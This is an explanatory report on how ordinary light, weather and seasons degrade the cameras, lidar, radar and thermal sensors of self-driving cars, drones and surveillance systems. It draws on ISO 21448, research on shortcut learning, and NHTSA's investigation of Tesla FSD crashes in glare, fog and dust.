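# Failures of deployed autonomous vehicles, drones and surveillance systems in ordinary light, weather and seasons

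## What counts as a failure caused by ordinary conditions?

Self-driving cars, drones and automated camera systems depend on machine perception, software that works out what is nearby from sensor readings. These systems sometimes fail in sun glare, fog, rain, standing water, darkness or a change of season, even though nobody has attacked them and no part has broken. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes one such failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

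An ordinary condition is a state of light, weather, surface or season that a system will meet in normal use and that nobody created to deceive it. Examples include low sun during a commute and the first snow of the winter. Stickers placed on a stop sign to make a camera misread it do not count. Hardware faults, such as a cracked lens, are also excluded. A camera that captures little because it faces the setting sun does count, since it is working as built. Ice on a sensor counts as weather because the sensor recovers when the ice melts.

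Rare catastrophes, such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge, also fall outside the definition, though they are harder to separate from ordinary conditions. A flooded road is unusual on any given day, but a fleet that operates through every storm season will encounter one. Glare, fog and dust are easier to classify as ordinary. NHTSA called all three "relatively common during vehicle operation" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the carmaker Tesla.

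Usage in the research literature is looser. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) lists weather and time of day as "adversarial driving scenarios", alongside vandalised traffic signs. It seems better to keep weather and vandalism apart, because only vandalism is deliberate and its remedies have little in common with those for fog.

### Sensors and the chain from sensing to action

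Four kinds of sensor recur in the cases. A camera records visible light, so it needs the sun, a street lamp or headlights. It captures colour and fine detail, but software has to work out the distances. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and speed towards or away from the sensor, but its picture is coarse. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, which varies with their temperature. It works in the dark, but objects about as warm as their background are hard to distinguish.

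Manufacturers use different combinations of sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision, despite its name. It relies on cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

Perception software then uses the readings to detect and classify objects, prediction software estimates where each one will go next, planning software picks a path and a speed, and motors turn the wheel or apply the brakes. A surveillance system has fewer stages and usually ends in an alarm or a match that a person may act on. An early error affects later stages, since a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the perception software never detected. The system can also fail when perception works well, as it did on the flooded road.

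### Levels of automation and the design domain

For road vehicles, it matters a great deal who is supposed to be watching. The usual six levels of driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets them out roughly as follows.

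| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot cope | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does both | The human | The human | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human and the car share the work | The human | The human | Restricted |
| 2 | Partial automation | The car does both | The human, at all times | The human | Restricted |
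| 3 | Conditional automation | The car does both | The car | A person who stays ready to take over | Restricted |
| 4 | High automation | The car does both | The car | The car itself | Restricted |
| 5 | Full automation | The car does both | The car | The car itself | No restriction |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system, such as FSD, steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the whole driving task within its limits. In fog, the question for a Level 2 car is therefore whether the system detected the fog and warned the driver in time. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to warn, so it has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such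 as a stop at the roadside.

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart for the public, places warnings and emergency interventions at Level 0. If automatic emergency braking misses a pedestrian at night, machine perception has therefore failed in a car with "no driving automation". Complaints about the scheme are common. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the clarity that J3016 offers and what its various audiences understand, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise. The scheme does not cover drones or surveillance cameras.

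The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, the set of roads or airspace, speeds, weather and light for which the developer designed the system. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". The domain is therefore a statement by the developer, and it can be wrong about what the system can do.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), for example, defines a domain for its California service that includes every speed limit, all times of day and night, and all rain and fog. Driverless operation stops only when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, and the company may restrict the service further in particular weather. Because the domain is so broad, Waymo could hardly excuse a failure in California fog by saying the car was not meant to operate there. The weather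 entry does not list standing water separately.

A condition can be within a system's design domain but rare in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a detector trained on summer footage is subject to distribution shift in November, when the trees are bare and the sun is low, even if its specification covers the whole year.

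### Two meanings of "confounder"

The word "confounder" turns up often in discussions of these failures, with two meanings that are worth separating.

In the looser sense, a confounder is a condition that degrades the sensor's input. Fog lowers contrast, glare washes out part of the image, and darkness removes detail. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports that weather and time of day strongly affected the quality and consistency of several leading models' predictions, measured by how far the models agreed with one another. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

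In the statistical sense, a confounder is a condition that coincided with the right answer in the training data, so the model learned to detect the condition instead of the object. Researchers call this a shortcut. In the standard example, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most pictures of cows contain grass, so a model can score well by detecting grass but then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

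*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and more than a third trusted the classifier before seeing any explanation of how it worked. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a better-known story about a tank detector that learned to detect the time of day probably never happened.

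Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, bring the idea to driving. Pedestrians and strollers often appear together, so a model may come to recognise pedestrians partly by the stroller. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the model may learn to slow down at intersections as such, and then react sluggishly when a car brakes somewhere else. In their notation S stands for the features of the scene, Y for the output and Z for a background condition that influences both. Ordinary training fits the probability of Y given S, which one can write out as

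P(Y | S) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) · P(z | S).

Each background condition z counts here in proportion to how often it accompanied those features. To isolate the effect of the features themselves, one weights each condition by how common it is overall:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) · P(z).

This correction fails in the wolf example. The sum requires a value for wolf-like features without snow, but none of the 20 training pictures shows such a wolf. Reweighting the pictures cannot supply that value, so someone has to photograph wolves in summer.

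A shortcut causes errors when the association the model learned no longer holds, a form of distribution shift that *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) calls correlation shift. Models that outline objects in an image can then draw a coherent outline but give the object the wrong label. Failures caused by shortcuts need different remedies from those caused by lost information. If fog has removed information from the image, another sensor or a lower speed may help. A shortcut can mislead a model even when the image is sharp, so software that only checks whether the lens is clear will not detect the problem.

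### Hazards without a fault

The car engineering standard for these failures is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published in June 2022. It covers systems that have no electrical or electronic faults but still behave dangerously, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or cope badly with varied environmental conditions. It lists weather among the possible causes. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on security weaknesses.

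The standard relies on two terms. A functional insufficiency is a weakness already in the system. It may be a gap in the specification, such as a failure to cover an uncommon road sign, or a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that activates the weakness and leads to a hazardous response. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy.

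On this account, fog leads to a crash only if it triggers a weakness in the system, the weakness produces dangerous behaviour, somebody is in the way, and nobody regains control in time. ISO gives a Level 2 example in which the car steers wrongly, the driver is not paying attention, and the camera that should detect the inattention also fails, because of a separate triggering condition. If any one of these were absent, no harm would follow, so a near miss can expose the same weakness as a fatal crash.

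A car that cannot cope with fog could also be said to have a design fault. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but defends having a separate standard because the two call for different measures. US regulators do not excuse a failure because no part is broken. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, used the engineers' term in July 2026, when he told companies that driverless cars' inability to handle emergency scenes was a "functional insufficiency" and that such scenes were not rare edge cases, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

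### Three kinds of failure

The chain from sensing to action and the design domain together give a rough sorting:

- In a perception failure, the system does not detect, or wrongly detects, what is there. Tesla's FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in several crashes that NHTSA reviewed.
- In a decision failure, the system detects the hazard but responds to it wrongly. Waymo's taxi detected the floodwater and drove on.
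- In operation outside the design domain, the system runs in conditions for which its maker did not specify it. A driver who switches it on in weather that the manual rules out is an example, and ISO counts this as misuse whether or not the car has a feature that should prevent it.

Failures do not always fit neatly into one category. Waymo described the water as "potentially untraversable", which suggests that the car had detected the water without establishing its depth. That could be called a perception failure followed by a bad decision. Many newer research systems also train perception, prediction and planning jointly, as Tang and colleagues describe, so an outsider may struggle to tell which stage failed. The developer also defines the design domain, and a narrow definition can mean that what would have been a perception failure is classed as somebody else's misuse.

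### Reduced visibility and the choice of cases

Regulators need a definition they can apply to a particular crash. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA defined "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep a partial automation system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote explains that a vehicle may clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, and that exposure compensation, which adjusts how much light the camera records, may deal with a light source shining into the lens.

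The definition thus depends on the vehicle as much as on the weather. The same low sun could count as a reduced visibility condition for one car but not for another with better exposure control. Rain and darkness can still count, since a downpour can be too heavy for the wipers to clear and a pedestrian may stand beyond the reach of the headlights. But the definition does not cover every ordinary condition. A flooded road in clear air does not reduce visibility, and a change of season may alter the scene a camera records without obscuring any of it.

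This report counts a case as a failure caused by ordinary conditions only if an investigator, a regulator or the operator has named the condition as a cause or possible cause, since a crash in fog may have happened for another reason. Cases also count only if nobody attacked the system and no part had broken, but nobody need have been hurt. When NHTSA asks Tesla for information on crashes, it also includes those where a consumer alleges that visibility was poor. That is sensible for an agency that can demand the vehicle's data and check. Without such data, an owner's video of a car swerving in the rain cannot show whether the cause was the rain, a worn tyre or a distracted driver. The stricter rule misses every failure that nobody with access to the records has looked into, and it favours places where regulators ask questions and publish the answers. It also admits conditions named in open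 investigations, which have not yet been proved to be the cause.

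## How do light, weather and seasons mislead sensors and the software behind them?

Fog or low sun can cause a crash by depriving the system of information it needs or by giving it wrong information. The effect depends on the sensor. Fog that hides a stopped car from a camera and a lidar barely affects radar, and a thermal camera that works well at midnight may fail to detect a pedestrian at dusk. The software then has to separate weak signals from noise, and it may have learned to rely on scenery that changes with the weather.

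### Cameras

A camera pixel collects photons, the particles of light, for a few thousandths of a second and converts the count into a brightness value. Once the pixel has collected as many photons as it can hold, it saturates and its value stays at the maximum, so a white van and the sun behind it come out equally white. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest light it can record before saturating and the faintest it can separate from noise.

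Road scenes often exceed the range of brightness that a camera can record. In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) simulated car cameras from the light source to the finished image. They note that headlamps and street lamps at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them, which is more than most sensors can capture in one exposure. Tunnels cause the same problem by day. In the simulated tunnel, the camera's main light detector saturated across the opening, where a car would need to detect the traffic ahead.

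At night, a camera with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure catches only a few dozen photons per pixel over large parts of the scene, according to Liu and colleagues. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should catch N of them is typically off by about √N. For 36 photons that is 6, or 17%. A dark coat that reflects 10% less light than the road behind it is therefore lost in the noise of any single pixel. Software can average over neighbouring pixels, but this helps little with a distant pedestrian who covers only a few of them.

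Some light also reaches the wrong part of the sensor and brightens areas of the image that should be dark, an effect called flare. This happens when light scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, or bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens. A modern coated surface reflects less than 1% of the light, and light that bounces between surfaces has to reflect twice to reach the sensor, so each such path usually carries less than a ten-thousandth of the original. But if a lamp is 100,000 times as bright as its surroundings, a reflection with a ten-thousandth of its brightness is still ten times as bright as those surroundings, unless it spreads out.

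A longer exposure brightens a dark scene but worsens flare. Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, and simulated a similar scene. A cyclist in the photographs and a motorcyclist in the simulation became easier to see as the exposure grew, but at the longest setting, flare from the headlights behind them covered much of their outlines. Split-pixel sensors reduce the problem by putting a large and a small light detector in every pixel. The small one is 100 times less sensitive, so it still records detail where the large one has saturated. In simulation, an image combining the two detectors' output showed the motorcyclist in front of the headlights and a deer in the dark.

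Since March 2025, manufacturers have also had a common standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025) for measuring the image quality of automotive cameras, including flare, dynamic range and noise. A good score does not show that a detector will find a pedestrian in the image.

A raindrop on a camera lens refracts light, which blurs or hides a small patch of the image, as *A synthetic digital city dataset for robustness and generalisation* describes. Snow and ice can cover the lens completely. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, fog leaves condensation on the lens, surrounds lamps with halos and, at night, scatters light back into the camera as a veil of glare.

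These effects lower a detector's confidence, the score between 0 and 1 that it attaches to each object it reports. *PaniCar* (2025) describes an experiment with ten 30-second videos of a car with emergency lights, filmed 15 minutes apart as daylight faded. Four object detectors recognised the car with high confidence whenever there was enough daylight or the emergency lights were off. When the lights flashed in the dark, the scores became less stable.

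### Lidar

A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than fog, rain, snow and dust do. Each laser pulse has to cross these twice, and each time droplets and particles scatter some of the light off course, which weakens the return from any object (attenuation). They also scatter some light straight back to the sensor, mostly from close by, and the lidar may register this backscatter as an object that is not there.

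*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two effects make each other worse. A lidar receiver records how much light comes back over time, picks out the peaks and typically passes on only the two or three strongest for each ray. If a bank of fog returns more light than the vehicle behind it, the receiver may drop the vehicle's peak, and better detection software cannot help because the vehicle is then missing from its input.

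Rain has a milder effect until it is heavy. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, reports that rain of 2 mm an hour cuts lidar range from 2 km to 1.2 km, which is still far more than a car needs to stop. But in heavy rain, the chance of detecting a distant object falls below 50%, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. The survey also lists false returns at close range in rain and in aerosols such as dust. A lidar error in rain was also a factor in the crashes of two Amazon delivery drones.

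Raindrops in the air weaken a lidar's pulse, while drops on the sensor's cover deflect or block it. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* therefore compares covers that repel water to different degrees. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* draws on several years of measurements at an outdoor test site, where rain and fog degraded all three sensors. Wet targets and wet sensor windows made this worse, in many cases even after the rain or fog had ended. A lidar's cover could therefore still be wet at the time of a crash, even if weather records for that minute show dry conditions.

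### A worked example: fog at 50 metres

Fog is the easiest condition to put into numbers. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Contrast falls exponentially with distance R, at a rate set by the extinction coefficient α:

contrast(R) = contrast in clear air · exp(−αR).

In fog, an object at distance R keeps a fraction exp(−αR) of its contrast. The visibility distance V is where that fraction falls to 5%, so α = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. With a visibility of 100 m, α is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 m away keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its return keeps only exp(−2αR) of its strength. At 50 m that is exp(−3), or about 5% of the return from the same object in clear air.

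The driver or the software also needs time and room to stop. A car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) covers 29 m during a one-second delay. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 29²/(2 · 7) ≈ 60 m, for a total of about 89 m. The table applies the same formulas to the three fog densities in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset.

| Visibility | α per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Lidar return left at 50 m | Contrast left at 89 m | Lidar return left at 89 m |
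|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m (light) | 0.018 | 40% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| 100 m (moderate) | 0.03 | 22% | 5% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 50 m (dense) | 0.06 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

Suppose that in moderate fog the system first detects a stationary car at 50 m. After the one-second delay 21 m remain, and the vehicle hits the car at about 23 m/s (52 mph). It could have stopped in time only from about 20 m/s (45 mph) or less. Slowing down therefore improves safety more than a modestly better detector would, provided that something detects the fog. A human supervisor can't be counted on to compensate for the late detection, because at 89 m the stationary car has 7% of its contrast, barely above the level that defines the limit of visibility.

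The calculation leaves several things out. It assumes uniform fog, as does the lidar simulation in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), but real fog is patchy. A lidar return of 5% may still be enough to detect a reflective number plate but too weak to detect a black coat. The formula also ignores backscatter, the light that the fog itself sends back, which can differ between fogs with the same visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticises models that tie backscatter to visibility alone, because it also depends on droplet sizes. The camera's advantage also shrinks at night, when an unlit obstacle is visible only by the car's own headlights, whose light has to cross the fog twice, as a laser pulse does.

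### Radar

Fog does not noticeably weaken the signal of a 77 GHz automotive radar, because fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, far less than the radar's wavelength of about 4 mm. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged at every fog density. Raindrops are much larger, and *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that intense rain produces false radar returns at short range.

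Radar's greater weakness is that it provides little detail in any weather. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, describes sparse returns and limited accuracy in height. Echoes that bounce off several surfaces can produce false detections or hide real objects. Radar also directly measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so it registers almost no speed for a pedestrian stepping straight across the road.

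*RadarOSV* (2026) describes failures in a system that builds a three-dimensional scene from radar. The system failed on pedestrians and queuing cars moving at less than 2 m/s. It could also assign the wrong velocity when two objects were at the same distance and less than about 14 degrees apart. At 30 m, that angle spans more than 7 m, enough to include a parked van and a person walking beside it.

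Radar has difficulty detecting pedestrians and bicycles because they reflect little of its signal. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports low detection of both and gives this as the main reason, along with interference from larger objects and a shortage of training examples. Radar works better in fog than other sensors do, but it is weak at detecting some of the road users fog puts most at risk.

Combining sensors can make detection worse if the software can't tell when to disregard one of them. *RAF* (2026) tested systems that add a camera to lidar and radar. The camera improved detection when it had a clear view. When something covered the whole image, the ordinary combined systems did worse than lidar and radar alone because they kept using features from the useless image. *RAF*'s proposed version learns to give unreliable parts of the image less weight, and it came close to the performance of lidar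 and radar alone when the image was covered.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera shows a person as a bright shape against a cold road. As the road warms up in the morning, the temperature difference shrinks and then vanishes, so even a camera that is working properly can't distinguish the person from the road. The same happens as the road cools in the evening. *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor* calls this loss of contrast between neighbouring objects thermal crossover and says that it normally occurs twice a day, though it can happen at any hour if the temperatures match.

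The angle of view affects contrast in thermal images. A camera on the ground often films its target against the horizon, which appears dark. A drone's camera points down at the ground, where contrast is much lower, so the operator has to consider air and ground temperatures before the flight, according to *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods on air-based collection platforms*.

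Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, studied surveillance cameras used to detect drones. They trained two generations of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, on several public collections of thermal video. Even the best combination missed more than 40% of the drones. The miss rate was higher during thermal crossover, but also for very small targets and against cluttered urban backgrounds.

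### The threshold trade-off

Every detector needs a threshold, a level below which it treats a signal as noise. As a simplified example, suppose the noise in a lidar receiver follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the software accepts any reading above 3 units. Noise alone exceeds the threshold about 0.13% of the time. If an object returns a signal of 5 units in clear air, the software detects it 98% of the time. If fog halves that signal to 2.5 units, the software detects the object only 31% of the time.

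Lowering the threshold to 1.5 units raises that to 84%, but noise then passes 6.7% of the time, about fifty times as often. A lidar with 200,000 rays per frame, and one chance of a false alarm on each, would record more than 13,000 false points instead of 270. A car that braked for them would be undrivable and would endanger the vehicles behind it. Filtering them out would make the lidar miss faint objects again, because a faint object and a patch of fog may return the same amount of light.

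Ikeda and colleagues measured this loss in real fog. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar in an outdoor car park, used a machine to drift fog in front of them and recorded 7,527 frames in 58 sequences. Their experimental lidar saved the full record of returning light, so they could check what an ordinary lidar would have kept. In sequences where at least 70% of the vehicles' clear-air return survived, the vehicle's return was among the three strongest peaks on 87.1% of the rays aimed at it. Where less than 40% survived, the figure was 34.9%, and a lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have captured the vehicle on 11.6% of those rays.

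The hardest grade does not necessarily represent exceptional fog. By the formula above, uniform fog with a visibility of 100 m leaves 41% of the return at 15 m. But a compact cloud from a machine may scatter light back differently from natural fog, and the experiment counted rays, not whole vehicles. A detector may still recognise a car from a third of its surface. It would have less data from a pedestrian, and the test included no pedestrians.

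Other filters can delay detection or remove real objects. Snowflakes seldom stay in one place, so software can filter them out by requiring an object to appear in several scans before accepting it. A lidar that scans ten times a second needs another 0.2 seconds for two more scans, during which a car at 29 m/s travels about 6 m. A shorter exposure or a rule that ignores washed-out regions removes false shapes caused by glare, but it may also remove a cyclist in front of the headlights.

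### Measurements in rain and snow

Software that detects objects in camera images applies a similar threshold to its confidence score. For *Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection*, Aldoski, Koren and Miletics (2026) filmed the same stretch of road, which had 55 traffic signs, with the same camera in sunshine and in rain. They used a lenient test, counting a sign as detected if the software found it in even one frame with a confidence of at least 0.25. The software found all 55 signs in sunshine and 33 in rain. It found 45 in the sunny video with artificial snow added.

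The average of the best score for each sign fell from 0.825 in sunshine to 0.408 in rain, with missed signs counted as zero. The 33 signs detected in rain averaged about 0.68, so most of the fall came from signs the detector missed. The rain recording was from a separate drive, so differences in light or traffic may have contributed. Aldoski and colleagues also simulated rain on the sunny video and got a similar average, 0.395, although the detected signs were far sharper in real rain by the study's measure. A simple check of image sharpness would therefore be a poor guide to how well the detector was working.

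In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that lidar detectors trained on clear-weather data unexpectedly performed better as snowfall increased. They tested five detectors on 4,100 labelled frames from winter drives in northern Michigan, containing about 30,000 cars. The same trend appeared in a second dataset, from Canada, after they adapted the detectors to a different lidar.

Falling snow still made detection worse. When Yang and Bos deleted the points that a filter identified as snowflakes, average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false alarms, rose by 6.72% on the Michigan data. But the upward trend remained, so those points did not explain it. Cars in the snowier frames had more lidar points on them (the correlation with snowfall was 0.82), although they were no closer. The likely explanation is snow lying on the cars, which makes them slightly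 larger and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint would reflect much of it away from the sensor.

Snow on the cars is a confounder. Someone who compared only the light-snow and heavy-snow frames would conclude that heavy snow is good for lidar, because the comparison mixes the effects of snow in the air and snow on the cars. The result may not carry over to pedestrians, who seldom stand still long enough to collect a coating. Removing the snowflakes from the Canadian data brought almost no benefit, and it could make distant people harder to detect, because this kind of filter removes isolated points and weak returns, and a distant person may produce both.

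Radar results can mislead in the same way. *RADE-Net* reports that all the radar and radar-camera models it compared did notably better in adverse weather than in normal conditions. Fog cannot strengthen a radar echo, so the bad-weather recordings presumably contained easier scenes.

### Learned cues and the tank story

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data met in use, can make a detector fail even when the signal is good. In the tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the choice of training data affected detection more than the model's generation or size did. They also warn that text that many thermal cameras print on the image, such as a time stamp, can become a shortcut if it appears in the training data but not in use, or the other way round. Radar models may likewise learn patterns specific to how one manufacturer's sensor processes data, according to *4D Radar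 Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*.

People usually illustrate such shortcuts with the story of the tank detector. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army wanted a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed the same wood with and without tanks and trained the network to tell the pictures apart. It succeeded, even on pictures held back from training, but failed completely on a new set taken in the same wood. The network had learned to detect shadows, because the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day.

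The story's logic is sound, because test pictures from the same batch as the training pictures share their weather and so cannot reveal that a detector has learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. But *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through decades of retellings and finds that they disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the clue the detector relies on is the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. No version leads back to a report of the experiment, and any citations stop at late sources such as Dreyfus.

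The search did turn up a real project, a system that Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Kanal and a colleague reported no failure in a 1964 paper, and the team's preliminary work already removed overall brightness from the images.

The legend probably began with a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin had stood up and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anybody confirmed this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that listeners repeated his suggestion until it became a finding, and that nobody could correct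 them because the reports were classified. This account is a reconstruction, and the talk may not have been about Kanal's system. But the lack of any source after so many years is reason enough not to use the story as evidence.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs. The specimens were kept in alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it used showed that it relied on the bubbles, not the insects.

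It is less clear how common such failures are. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that they are rarer than the popularity of the tank story suggests. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of training images and add lighter and darker copies, which makes overall brightness a poor cue for a classifier to rely on. Classifiers usually perform worse on new data, but they don't become useless. In a 2011 test, the accuracy of a car classifier trained on one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% on another. These are fair objections to the original tank story, but changing an image's brightness does not correct for snow on the ground or bare trees.

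Dietterich advised randomising the order of the photographs, even without knowing what might otherwise go wrong. Nobody can randomise the seasons that a fixed surveillance camera records, so the nearest substitute is to film the same place for a full year.

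## What happened when driver-assistance cars met glare, fog and dust?

The best-documented failures of driver assistance in poor visibility are the crashes NHTSA is investigating in Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. FSD is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise at all times, so the investigators are examining the warnings drivers received as well as what the cameras failed to detect.

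### The fatal crash in Arizona

One of the nine crashes, on Interstate 17 at Rimrock, Arizona, was fatal. Police put it just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, while NHTSA's files list it under 28 November. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane, according to a police statement that the broadcaster KQED reported. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene.

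At that hour in late November, the Arizona sun is about to set. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the crash, according to the car news site Carscoops. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that glare had also caused the earlier collision, so human drivers had already crashed in the same light. An attentive driver without FSD might not have stopped in time either.

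But a driver dazzled by the sun knows it and can slow down. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency made that finding about the crashes as a group, not about this one specifically. Story's daughter sued Tesla, and the company settled.

### Cameras without radar

When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which checks whether the camera images are good enough and warns the driver if they are not. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

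When Tesla stopped using radar, it lost a sensor that keeps working in glare and fog and can be used to check the cameras. If radar detects a vehicle ahead that the cameras miss, the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. A camera-only system has to detect poor visibility from the images themselves, and an image with no vehicle in it may mean either that the road is clear or that fog is hiding one.

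### The nine crashes

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants it. The table compares the agency's figures at the start of each stage.

| | Preliminary evaluation, October 2024 | Engineering analysis, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
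| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Injury crashes | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Further incidents to analyse | None listed | 6 |

NHTSA may have counted the fatal crash as one of the two injury crashes, which would explain why it lists only one injured person. Seven of the nine crashes came from reports under the Standing General Order, and Tesla supplied information on the other two.

Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which the system either did not detect that its view had degraded or alerted the driver too late to react. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of these crashes there were.

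NHTSA's summaries do not separate crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle from those in which it never detected one, so it is unclear how many of the crashes better tracking might have prevented. If FSD had detected a car before it disappeared into glare, the software could have used that earlier detection to slow down. If it never detected the car, only a warning about the visibility itself could have helped.

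The agency also doesn't say how many seconds "immediately before" means. With a one-second delay before braking, a car at 65 mph needs about 89 m to stop, as in the fog calculation earlier. At that speed it covers 89 m in about three seconds, so a driver alerted less than about three seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle can't avoid it by braking alone. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake needs the alert about 4.6 seconds ahead.

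In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA wrote that the reported circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

#### A narrower defect

NHTSA has changed its description of the alleged defect. It first described a failure of FSD's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The next month, its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) to Tesla still concerned the system's ability to detect and respond to such situations. By March 2026, NHTSA was alleging that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

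The newer wording suits a Level 2 system, in which the driver is the fallback. It may also be easier to prove, because the car's records should show whether and when an alert appeared. But it allows a remedy that improves only the warning, so a car could alert its driver to fog in good time and still fail to detect the lorry ahead.

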